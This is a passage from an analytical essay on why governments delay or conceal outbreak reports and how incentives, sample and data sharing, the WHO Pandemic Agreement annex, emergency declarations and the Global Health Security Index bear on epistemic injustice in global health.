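China's handling of SARS is the standard example of concealment. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) traces it to 27 November 2002, when an early-warning system that scans online media alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information, but it dismissed the request. The WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong media reported an epidemic of unusual pneumonia. This time China confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control.

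Later that month a doctor from Guangdong, the province where the outbreak began, spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people, including a tourist from Toronto and a flight attendant from Singapore. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, but China did not let WHO teams into Guangdong until early April. By May there were 7,000 infections in 30 countries. Laxminarayan and Malani judge that an earlier report could have saved many hundreds of lives.

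Fear of economic harm was part of the reason China concealed SARS. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* describes China's initial worry that disclosure would damage its economy and foreign trade. The worry was reasonable, since Chinese hotels lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. But China was also changing its national leaders that winter, which gave officials a domestic reason to avoid bad news, and the International Health Regulations of the time did not require a report. SARS is therefore evidence that governments sometimes conceal outbreaks, but it doesn't show how much of the concealment came from fear of foreign bans.

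It was not testimonial smothering, either. The WHO kept asking for information, and the Chinese government had little reason to think the WHO would misunderstand the answer.

After SARS, states revised the rules to let the WHO share information from unofficial sources with other governments when the affected country does not cooperate and the danger is great enough. This raises *d* in the formula. Ge tested the effect by counting reports in Disease Outbreak News, the WHO's public record of outbreaks, before and after the revised rules took effect in 2007. Reports rose for countries politically isolated from the United States and its allies, but not for countries isolated from China or Russia. Ge's explanation is that countries close to the West already expected more help and fewer bans, so they had less to hide. But the WHO writes Disease Outbreak News, and the reform made it easier for the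 WHO to publish without a country's agreement, so some of the rise may come from the WHO publishing more freely rather than from governments disclosing more.

### Studies of reporting delay

The most direct test across many countries is Catherine Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019), which uses data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. It finds evidence that delays come partly from unwillingness to report outbreaks, not only from inability to detect them. According to *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Katz and colleagues, 2024), Worsnop found that countries with more to lose from trade or travel barriers tended to report later, as did countries with stronger domestic political opposition. Both patterns held after she controlled for the capacity to detect an outbreak.

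These are correlations, and countries that depend on tourism differ from others in many ways. But the finding is more convincing because foreign visitors and trading partners make an outbreak harder to hide, which on its own should have led exposed countries to report sooner. The study probably also misses the most successful concealment, since an outbreak that nobody reported has no reporting date.

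The accounts of officials are less consistent. Talwar and colleagues describe two studies in which officials working with national focal points, the offices that report to the WHO, named fear of damage to tourism and trade as an important barrier. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, however, reports no evidence of intentional non-compliance, although some focal points worried about how the WHO might use their information. This is only slightly reassuring, because people who had hidden an outbreak would have little reason to tell a researcher.

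In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories. Half rated a lack of staff as a high-impact barrier to reporting, a larger share than for any other barrier. The survey and follow-up interviews also indicated that economic and reputational concerns hindered reporting. The sample was small and self-selected, and many respondents worked at local or provincial level, where staff don't decide whether to notify the WHO.

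The best evidence on changing incentives comes from meningitis. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied reports to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Two policies changed governments' incentives to report. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have the vaccine, which then cost $55. Officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease, so a government that reported cases could draw scrutiny to its own pilgrims. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a threshold.

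The researchers measured the yearly change in the share of countries that reported any meningitis, using data from 1980 onwards and leaving out the two years in which the policies began. They used measles as a comparison, because neither policy affected the incentive to report it. The estimates below show the change in trend, in percentage points a year:

| | After the Saudi rule (1989–1995) | With vaccine supply (1997–2002) |
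|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |

A fall of 5 percentage points a year for seven years adds up to about 19 of the 54 countries. Neither change for measles was statistically significant. When the researchers compared meningitis with measles, the fall after the Saudi rule was only marginally significant, while the rise with vaccine supply remained clear. The study is therefore stronger evidence that rewards increase reporting than that penalties reduce it.

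The details fit the incentive explanation. Reporting declined mostly in countries outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. A country that had always had few cases could plausibly report none, but a country in the belt could not. If the Saudi rule had instead reduced the disease itself through vaccination, which Laxminarayan and colleagues also considered, reporting should have fallen sharply in the worst-affected countries too.

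The fall may have another explanation. The 1987 outbreak reached many countries at once, and those that rarely had meningitis may have had no cases once it ended, which would also produce a larger drop outside the belt. This does less to explain why the decline continued until 1995. The rise after 1996 may also have another explanation, since the WHO standardised its meningitis reporting method at about the same time. But better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind cannot prove causation. A vaccination rule is also a much milder penalty than a travel ban, so the size of the effect does not apply to cases like Omicron.

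### Weak surveillance before the 2026 Ebola declaration

Reports are often late simply because nobody knew about the outbreak. For African outbreaks that appeared in Disease Outbreak News between 1996 and 2014, the median time from the first known patient's symptoms to discovery was 27 days. A government cannot conceal an outbreak that nobody has discovered, although it may have chosen not to pay for the laboratories that would have detected it sooner.

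Discovery of the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda was late in this way. By the time Uganda declared an outbreak in mid-May, the virus had been spreading undetected for months, according to Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. They looked back through reports from their own open surveillance programme and found four clusters of illness in the region that resembled a viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola:

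| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | North Kivu, DRC | A suspected Ebola case, with laboratory results unresolved |
| 10 March | Kasaï, DRC | A fatal illness with secondary cases and a negative Ebola test |
| 30 March | Burundi, near the DRC border | 35 cases and five deaths, with negative tests for the major viruses of the Ebola family and more than 200 other pathogens |
| 22 April | South Sudan | Three suspected cases, with negative initial tests |

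Nobody has shown that the Bundibugyo virus caused any of these clusters. The one in Burundi may well have had another cause, given how many tests came back negative. Bhadelia and colleagues argue that the clusters point to gaps in follow-up after a negative result. In each case, investigators went out and the first tests found nothing, but nobody formally reported that the matter was resolved.

The governments sent teams whose work outsiders could follow, which they would hardly have done if they wanted to hide Ebola, so this looks much more like a failure of capacity than of will. Incentives may still have played a part. A health ministry that expects a travel ban if it finds Ebola has less reason to order a second round of tests after the first comes back negative. There is no direct evidence that any ministry reasoned this way in the spring of 2026. Fear of a ban and the shortage of laboratories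 would both have reduced testing, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Countries that reported anyway

Penalties do not always prevent reports, as South Africa and Botswana show. Richard Lessells and other South African scientists expected travel bans over Omicron but announced the variant anyway. Kenya and Nigeria reported their first Ebola cases in October 2026, while the American restrictions on Uganda were still in force.

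These cases refute the strong claim that penalties always silence countries. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that penalties sometimes deter reporting, because Omicron would have been nearly impossible to hide once Botswana and Hong Kong had found it too. If the chance of discovery in the formula is 0.95, hiding brings an expected loss of 76 units and reporting a loss of 40, so a selfish government would also have reported Omicron. The scientists had a better motive than self-interest, but their decision is not evidence of what a government would do about a slow outbreak in a remote district, with a good chance that nobody abroad would notice.

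Comparing the number of known cases of reporting and concealment will make deterrence look weaker than it is. Countries that report despite a likely penalty become well known for it, while outbreaks that are successfully hidden are not counted.

No study has yet shown that countries have reported outbreaks more slowly since the Omicron bans. Predictions of slower reporting rest on the formula's logic and on older evidence. Talwar and colleagues ran their survey between November 2023 and August 2024, but had no earlier round to compare it with. A proper test would need the dates when governments learned of outbreaks as well as the dates when they told the WHO. Researchers would then check whether the gap between the two grew after November 2021, and whether it grew most in countries that depend on tourism. Even then, changes in laboratory capacity since the pandemic could hide an effect or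 create a false one.

### Paying countries that report

If losses deter countries from reporting outbreaks, other countries could pay for some of those losses. In *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* (Think Global Health, 8 October 2026), Robert Agyarko and nine co-authors propose that governments, development banks and regional organisations set up a fund or an insurance scheme for countries that report dangerous outbreaks. They compare it to schemes that compensate farmers for diseased livestock or people for vaccine injuries, where someone bears a private loss for the public's benefit.

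Payment would follow automatically when the WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) or the newer "pandemic emergency". The amounts would be fixed in advance to avoid months of assessing the actual damage. Poorer countries would receive more, and high-income countries would receive nothing. Agyarko and colleagues say that money could arrive within days of the first reports, and that such a scheme could have paid the DRC and Uganda in 2026. The timing would have worked for Uganda, because the PHEIC came two days after the country declared its outbreak.

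The choice of trigger is the weakest part of the proposal. Agyarko and colleagues cite the Omicron bans as an example of the problem, but COVID-19 had already been a PHEIC since January 2020, so South Africa's report led to no new declaration. Unless the rules also covered new variants, the scheme would have paid nothing. Most outbreaks never become a PHEIC, yet some still bring restrictions. If a government sees a one in five chance that its report will lead to a declaration, a payment of 10 units has an expected value of only 2 when it decides whether to report. The payment would have to be 50 units to have the effect shown in the table. A broader trigger would fix this, but the scheme would then also pay for more false alarms.

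The scheme would also need to exclude countries that had concealed their outbreaks, because hidden epidemics can end in a PHEIC too. If the country received the money either way, the 10 units would raise the value of hiding by 5 units in the example, and half of the incentive would be gone. But proving concealment takes time, and withholding money from a country during an epidemic would hurt patients who had no part in the decision. Laxminarayan and Malani make a similar objection to punishing late reporters by withdrawing aid.

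Vaccines and other medical supplies avoid some of these difficulties. The meningitis scheme has sent close to 30 million doses to countries that could show they had an outbreak. A country without meningitis has little use for the vaccine, so it would gain little from a false report. Countries also don't have to wait for a PHEIC to be declared. But medical supplies don't replace lost tourism income, and they would have been little help at the start of the 2026 epidemic because no licensed vaccine against the Bundibugyo virus existed.

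Any fund would have to be large. One estimate put South Africa's direct losses from the Omicron restrictions at $600 million. allAfrica (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for outbreak preparedness, made up to $220.6 million available for the entire Ebola response. That money was for fighting the disease and did not cover lost trade.

Governments would also have to trust that the money would come. Donors had pledged about $3 billion for the Ebola response by late October but had paid out only 35% of it, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026). If a government expects to receive only 35% of the promised aid, *A* in the formula falls from 20 to 7. Reporting is then worth −53, while hiding is still worth −40, so the first 13 units of any compensation would only replace the missing aid.

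## Epistemic objectification and the sharing of samples and data

Countries that report outbreaks want compensation for their losses, and some also object that foreign governments and companies take their virus samples and genetic sequences but ignore what their scientists think. This is epistemic objectification, which means treating a person or group as a source of data and not as someone whose judgement counts.

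### Informants and sources of information

The idea comes from a distinction that the philosopher Edward Craig drew in 1990 between informants and sources of information. An informant is someone who tells an inquirer what she wants to know. A source of information is anything from which she can read off a fact, such as a barometer or tree rings. People can be either. Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, which shows that the afternoon was sunny. His words can also be a source of information. Someone who overhears him telling a companion that he forgot his sun cream learns about the weather, even though the friend hasn't told the eavesdropper anything.

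The moral difference lies in trust. Fricker borrows an example from Annette Baier in which Kant's neighbours tell the time by his regular habits. If he oversleeps, they may be late, but he has not let them down. But if a neighbour asks him the time and he answers carelessly, she has a real complaint, because she trusted him to answer responsibly.

In her 2007 book, Fricker used Craig's distinction to explain what is wrong with testimonial injustice even when it has no further consequences. A prejudiced hearer refuses to let the speaker be anything more than a source, which demotes the speaker from informant to mere source and so from subject to object. Learning from someone without asking them is not wrong in itself. A host who sees a guest's wet umbrella and concludes that it is raining has wronged nobody.

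José Medina, another philosopher, objects that hearers can wrong people even when they treat them as informants. A hearer may ask questions and believe the answers but forget that the speaker is also an inquirer with questions of her own. His objection fits complaints about global health better than the tree-stump comparison, since few foreign officials would deny that South African virologists can think.

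Fricker also helps identify who is wronged as a knower when a whole laboratory network makes a discovery. She argues that a group can be an informant in its own right if its members jointly commit to being trustworthy on the subject. A national sequencing network that checks its findings and announces them in its own name could plausibly meet that condition.

### South African sequences and South African advice

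Foreign governments acted on the Omicron sequences at once but rejected South African scientists' advice that travel bans would not help. Critics could call this a clear case of objectification, because the governments used the scientists as a source of data without trusting their judgment.

Scientists in Botswana and South Africa published the sequences for strangers to use, so using them was not wrong in itself. A foreign researcher who downloads a genome is in much the same position as the eavesdropper in Fricker's example. The complaint therefore has to be about the rejected advice.

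But governments overrule their own scientists too. In September 2020 Britain's scientific advisers listed a short national lockdown among the measures to consider immediately. Ministers chose milder measures and did not order a second lockdown in England until November. They may have been wrong, but they had asked for the advice and heard it. Rejecting someone's judgement after considering it still treats them as a person with a judgement to offer.

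What would distinguish objectification from ordinary disagreement is mostly how the government reached its decision:

- Did it ask the scientists what they thought, or only for their data?
- Did it explain why it was departing from their advice?
- Could a good reply have changed the decision?
- Would it have treated scientists from another foreign country in the same way?

The record on Omicron is mixed. Britain acted on the evening of the public announcement, which left little time to consult anyone. But British MPs later treated Angelique Coetzee of the South African Medical Association as an informant when they questioned her about how ill her patients were. British scientists also had little chance to influence the bans over the Alpha variant. In an emergency, governments may treat most foreign laboratories as sources, whoever runs them. That is a poor use of experts, but without prejudice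 it is not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

The evidence is better for the wrong Medina describes. Governments wanted South Africa's results on Omicron but did not make sure that laboratory supplies could reach its scientists despite the bans. Britain's failure looks more like an oversight than contempt, since it had exempted cargo flights.

### Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples

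The best-known dispute over samples began in late 2006, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu viruses to the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance network. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Countries sent samples to the network free of charge, and its laboratories used them to track changes in the virus and prepare strains for vaccine makers.

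Green explains that Indonesia objected that outsiders, including researchers and a drug company, had used its earlier samples without permission. The company was making a vaccine that Indonesians would not be able to get. The government wanted a say over who used its viruses, and affordable access to the vaccines companies made from them. It appealed to "viral sovereignty", the idea that a country owns the virus samples found within its borders.

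Indonesia's demand for vaccine and its demand for permission and credit concern different wrongs. Foreign researchers could have asked permission and shared authorship while Indonesia still went without vaccine, and a company could have donated vaccine without anyone consulting an Indonesian scientist. Only the second demand is clearly about how others treated Indonesians as knowers.

Governments took until 2011 to agree on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Vaccine makers and richer countries got a dependable supply of viruses, because countries undertook to send samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential to the WHO network promptly. In return, developing countries got these commitments:

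- Companies that receive the viruses sign contracts with the WHO. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine production or reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices.
- Companies that use the network pay an annual contribution, about $28 million in total, most of it for preparedness in countries that need help.
- Laboratories in the network must credit those that supplied the samples and try to involve their scientists in research and publications.

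The rule on credit and participation comes closest to a remedy for objectification, and it does not depend on how much vaccine anyone donates. But Indonesia did not get a veto over each use of its viruses. The framework covers only influenza, so it would not have applied to Omicron. Its contracts apply to physical samples, but companies can now do much of their work from a genetic sequence alone. No influenza pandemic has yet tested whether the contracts would deliver the promised doses.

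### How GISAID protects credit

GISAID, the database to which Botswana's scientists uploaded the Omicron genomes, addresses the part of Indonesia's complaint that concerned credit. It began in 2008 as an influenza database. Anyone may use it for free, but users must identify themselves and accept its terms. They must credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and share the data only with people who have accepted the same terms.

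GenBank, a public database in the United States, lets users download data without registering. That difference explains why Green calls GISAID open-access while a health law specialist quoted in *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) calls it closed. A newer database, Pathoplexus, lets scientists release their data openly or restrict its use for a limited time.

Credit rules matter most to small laboratories. A large foreign team can often analyse a new genome faster than the laboratory that sequenced it, and without such rules the team could publish first and barely mention the laboratory. But the rules come with restrictions on resharing data, which make it harder to combine data from several databases or to publish everything needed to repeat an analysis. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers pushed for sequences to be shared without any restrictions. Being named in the acknowledgements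 also doesn't mean that anyone asked the laboratory what its findings meant, and it doesn't provide access to vaccines.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most disputed part, the system for sharing pathogens and benefits, for a later annex. Unusually for a treaty, countries cannot sign the Agreement until they finish the annex (Governing Pandemics Snapshot, 2026).

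Under Article 12, governments promise to rapidly share samples and sequences from pathogens with pandemic potential and, "on an equal footing", to share the benefits fairly ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as it produces them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore aim to supply about 10 million, at least half of them free.

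The Agreement has weaker provisions for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) that is not also a pandemic emergency. The annex must include options for access to medical products, but Article 12 sets no percentage. This matters for Ebola because it is much more likely to cause regional epidemics than a pandemic.

The negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. In July they considered two competing designs, which Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, binding contracts and permanent identifiers for tracing samples and sequences. They differ mainly in who controls the data:

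| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data are | Stay with a national or regional institution, which runs the analysis and releases only the results | In existing databases that the WHO recognises |
| Who sets the terms of access | Common rules, to which the institution can add its own | Common rules, with the supplying country choosing how openly to share |
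| When obligations begin | Before a user gets access | Vary by type of user and by whether there is an emergency |
| Main objection | Could slow research | Could let companies use data without owing anything |

The African proposal responds to the worry about speed by citing a European genomic system that covers 22 countries and can return results in about 5 to 30 minutes. But that speed does not show that remote queries can replace access to raw data. Tracing how Omicron reached England required comparing genomes from around the world, and such work would be harder if each country controlled access to its own genomes and set its own terms.

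According to the slides for the European proposal, *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), "No country is forced to share openly." But if several countries have a virus and one releases its sequence without conditions, companies can use that sequence, and the other countries lose much of their bargaining power. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that the hybrid model allows anonymous access and sharing without an obligation to provide benefits.

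The two sides also disagree about contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts that would link access and benefits from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full obligations during early research could slow that research, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. China belongs to the Group for Equity, one of the blocs behind the drafts, so the dispute is not simply between rich and poor countries.

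In September the negotiators discussed when a country would have to share. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for Third World Network, that many countries, especially developed ones, wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others wanted to assess the risk first, because the pathogen might come from a remote animal population and pose no immediate danger to people. One delegate from a developing country said that governments like his could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused to provide benefits early in an outbreak. Negotiators also had not settled whether the system would cover new variants of known pathogens, such as Omicron.

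The ninth round of talks, in November 2026, also ended without a finished annex. Governments now aim to complete it for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). As of December 2026, the Agreement therefore binds no country or company.

### Whether unequal benefits are an epistemic wrong

Some philosophers describe a wrong called epistemic appropriation, in which powerful groups use marginalised people's knowledge while "credit and benefits bypass the original knowers" (Quaresmini et al.). The idea can be applied to vaccines. Mbali (2024) points out in *The End of the Beginning?* that during the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists made vast amounts of data about the virus accessible, while companies used long, exclusive patents to restrict access to the resulting products.

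According to this argument, a vaccine against a new variant depends on the people who find and sequence the variant as well as those who design the vaccine. Patents reward the designers but generally not the sequencers, as though finding a variant were just collecting raw material. If people undervalue that work because African laboratories do it, the unequal benefits follow from a failure to recognise Africans as knowers.

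The reply is that unfair access to vaccines is a distributive wrong, meaning that people get too small a share of something they need. People in a country that has no laboratory and has contributed no data need the vaccine just as much, and their claim to it is just as strong. Article 12 reflects this because it allocates products by risk and need, not by who supplied the virus. The lack of reward is also not limited to poorer countries, since the British scientists who sequenced Alpha had no automatic claim to vaccine profits. Calling the problem epistemic could also point to the wrong remedy, because a journal can give Congolese scientists full credit while Congolese patients still receive no vaccine.

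The reply is convincing about vaccines. Quaresmini and colleagues, who want to measure epistemic injustice partly through unequal distributions, accept that an epistemic wrong can be separated from its material effects. But the reply does not answer complaints about permission, authorship and who chooses the research questions, which would remain even if everybody had enough vaccine.

Control over data does not fully remedy objectification. Under the federated model, a foreign company could send a query to a national institution and receive an automatic answer without speaking to any of its scientists. The country would have more bargaining power, but its scientists would still serve as a source of information.

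### Samples as bargaining chips

After the Omicron bans, some people advised poorer countries to stop sharing sequences until they received better treatment. Victoria Fan, a health policy researcher at the University of Hawaii, told Green that these countries "don't have much other leverage". Indonesia's experience partly supports her argument, since its refusal led to the influenza framework, although that took more than four years.

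The main argument against withholding samples and data is the harm that delay would cause. *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023) reports that the first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days after a Chinese scientist shared the virus's sequence online. At the rate Omicron spread early on, infections would multiply about twelvefold in two weeks. The delay would also harm people in other poor countries, who did nothing to cause the dispute.

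Withholding also works only while nobody else has the virus, so it would have achieved little with Omicron. A country has the most leverage before a virus spreads, which is also when early warning could do the most good.

Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that works on access to medicines, wants to separate benefits from access to samples. It argues that companies will often be able to get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere, and so will have little reason to accept obligations in exchange for it. It proposes that governments instead require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a binding agreement with the WHO on access to that product. Scientists could then share sequences freely without weakening anyone's claim to vaccines.

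Pakistan's delegation has rejected the premise that companies can simply go elsewhere. It argued in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Separating the two is also politically difficult, because the plan would work only if governments with large medicine markets adopted the sales rule, and some of them have resisted broad contractual obligations. Poorer countries would give up their leverage in return for laws that others might never pass.

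Agreeing on terms before an outbreak is easier to defend than withholding a sequence during one, because nobody waits for a warning while diplomats bargain. Lawrence Gostin, a global health lawyer at Georgetown University, calls withholding "a very bad solution" but accepts that some countries have no other leverage. He told Green that a good agreement would guarantee access to the benefits of shared data and compensate countries that suffer travel or trade bans for sharing it. Article 12 covers only the benefits. Even with a finished annex, it could give a country in South Africa's position a better claim to vaccines but no compensation for lost tourism.

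## Hermeneutical injustice and who defines an emergency or good preparedness

Critics say that richer countries decide what counts as being well prepared and largely decide which outbreaks matter, a decision that comes before any dispute over samples. This is a charge of hermeneutical injustice, the kind of epistemic injustice that comes from a gap in shared concepts.

### A missing concept or an ignored one

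When Carmita Wood applied for unemployment benefit, neither she nor the officials had an accepted name for what her professor had done. If she had known the phrase "sexual harassment" and explained it clearly, but the officials had seen no reason to learn it, she would still have lost her claim. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus calls this second case willful hermeneutical ignorance, in which marginalised people have worked out concepts that fit their experience but powerful people refuse to use them.

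Health researchers often use the term "hermeneutical injustice" for two problems. *Epistemic injustice in climate health research* (Wild, Capon and colleagues, 2026) applies it both to groups that lack concepts for their own experience and to groups whose knowledge is not recognized in "dominant knowledge systems".

People who lack a concept need a chance to compare experiences, as Wood and the other women did, while people whose concept others ignore need votes, money or allies. An ignored concept is also easier to find than a missing one, because it leaves a record, such as a rejected proposal or an article that nobody followed up.

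### The threshold of "international concern"

Before 2026, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) four times for Ebola or mpox, a relative of smallpox once called monkeypox:

| Disease | Earlier history | PHEIC declared | Reported cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | About 1,700 in four West African countries |
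| Ebola | The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) reported an outbreak in August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | About 2,500, nearly all in the DRC |
| Mpox | First known human case in the DRC in 1970 | 23 July 2022 | About 16,000 in 75 countries |
| Mpox | Cases in the DRC rose sharply from 2023 | 14 August 2024 | About 17,500 in Africa that year, most without laboratory confirmation |

Mpox is the critics' best example. *Mpox and the Ethics of Outbreak Management* recounts how the world largely neglected the disease for five decades, until it spread through Europe and North America in 2022. Ifedayo Adetifa, who then led Nigeria's disease control agency, said in *Monkeypox*, a 2022 article in the WHO's journal, that the world would have been better placed if it had listened to "the experts on the ground". Nigerian doctors who had treated patients in a 2017 outbreak had already written in 2019 that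 sexual transmission was plausible, and sex was the main route of spread in 2022.

The Nigerian doctors had the words to describe what they saw. They published it in English, in ordinary medical terms, and few people acted on it. Anne Rimoin, an American epidemiologist quoted in the same article, said of the virus's spread in Africa that "we've done nothing about it because we think it doesn't concern us". She was describing indifference, which can exist even when everyone understands the problem.

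The WHO does not declare emergencies only for rich countries. Of the seven PHEICs between 2009 and early August 2024 listed in Medical Xpress' *Africa's CDC declares mpox a public health emergency* (2024), two were for Ebola in Africa, and those for polio and Zika also concerned diseases that mainly affected poorer countries. Delay is the better complaint. Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues (2026), in *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, note that thousands of mpox cases diagnosed in the DRC brought no international response for months.

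Defenders of the WHO can reply that the International Health Regulations (IHR) define an emergency by cross-border risk, so an epidemic can kill many people in one country without qualifying. This definition explains the mpox declarations fairly well. The 2022 epidemic had killed only a handful of people when the WHO declared it an emergency, but it had reached 75 countries. In 2024 the WHO declared an emergency within about a month of the first cases in Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda.

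The reply works less well for Ebola in 2014. By the end of May the virus had spread from Guinea to Liberia and Sierra Leone, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic out of control, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. Disregard for Africans is one possible explanation. Another comes from internal emails, later published by the Associated Press, in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. If those worries were the main reason, the officials delayed partly because they expected a reporting penalty.

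Citing the treaty also doesn't explain why states chose cross-border risk as the test. According to Health Policy Watch's *In Historic Step* (2024), negotiators of the 2024 amendments considered but rejected an alternative, a "traffic light" system that would have let the WHO declare regional emergencies or warn of events with global potential.

African governments had already set up their own system for declaring regional emergencies. In July 2022 the African Union authorised Africa CDC to declare a "public health emergency of continental security", according to allAfrica's *Mpox Outbreaks in Africa Constitute a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security*. The agency first did so on 13 August 2024, for mpox, after consulting about 600 people and receiving a unanimous recommendation from its expert group, chaired by the South African epidemiologist Salim Karim. By then African countries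 had reported 517 mpox deaths that year, and 60% of the DRC's cases were in children under 15. Africa CDC said the continent needed at least 10 million vaccine doses and had access to 200,000.

The WHO declared its own emergency the next day, though its expert committee was already due to meet, so the timing does not show that it followed Africa's lead. The two organizations can also disagree. The WHO ended its mpox emergency in September 2025, whereas Africa CDC's experts unanimously advised keeping the continental one because the fall in cases was not yet stable. In the summer of 2026, 11 African countries still confirmed 1,153 cases in six weeks (allAfrica, *11 African Countries Record 1,153 Mpox Cases in Six Weeks*, 2026). Africa CDC also declared a continental emergency for the 2026 Ebola epidemic.

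African institutions had the idea of a regional emergency and could explain it and act on it, but they had no way to get it recognised in Geneva. It is harder to say whether this was unjust, since African states have the same vote on the IHR as other states, though not the same money or staff for negotiations. A lower threshold would also have drawbacks for the countries it is meant to help. In 2026 the United States barred travellers from three African countries the day after the PHEIC was declared, and an earlier alarm might simply bring earlier bans.

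### The Global Health Security Index

The dispute over preparedness centres on a ranking published in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared. The *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Analysts used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment, which includes political stability and public trust. Each country's overall score, from 0 to 100, was a weighted average of its category scores.

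The average score on the first Global Health Security Index was 40.2. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and Britain second, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. Both then had some of the worst early COVID-19 epidemics among rich countries.

People from poorer countries had some part in designing the index. The advisory panel of 21 experts included two from Uganda and one each from Liberia and Nigeria. But American foundations paid for the index and American institutions led it. The analysts invited every government to check its data through its embassy. Only 16 replied, and Sierra Leone was the only African country among them.

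Some of the scores look odd in hindsight. GHS Index's *United States* gives the country 0 for exercising its response plans but 100 for trade and travel restrictions, an indicator that rewarded governments that had not recently imposed any. Within months of the index's publication, the United States had barred most foreigners arriving from China. The indicator also barely distinguished between countries, since the world average was 97.4. In NTI's *Risky Business*, the index's makers responded to criticism of the high American score by saying that their public national data did not cover how individual states carried out testing.

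The Global Health Security Index (GHSI) did poorly in early comparisons with COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky et al., 2020) found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, meaning that countries rated as better prepared had slightly more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* says that the index failed its first real test in most published studies.

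Those studies had two serious problems. A country that tests few people records few COVID-19 deaths, and a young population suffers fewer of them. Both make poorer countries look more successful than they were. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number whatever the recorded cause, and calculated

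*mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American death rates for each age group*

Suppose two invented countries have a million people each, but one has an older population. At American rates, the older country would have 2,400 deaths and the younger one 800. If 2,400 people die in the older country and 1,600 in the younger, the younger country has fewer deaths but did twice as badly for its age, because its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 2, against 1 for the older country.

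Ledesma and colleagues compared the index with excess deaths in 183 countries. The correlation was 0.11 before they adjusted for age and −0.39 afterwards, when higher scores went with fewer deaths. The link remained when they adjusted for national income, but it did not appear when they used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on the deaths that countries reported. Several of the researchers, including Nuzzo, had helped to make the index.

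*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the same reversal. For each 10% increase in index score, countries had 3% more reported deaths 300 days after their first case. Adjusting for unreported deaths changed this to 7% fewer, and adjusting for age as well made it 10% fewer. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance.

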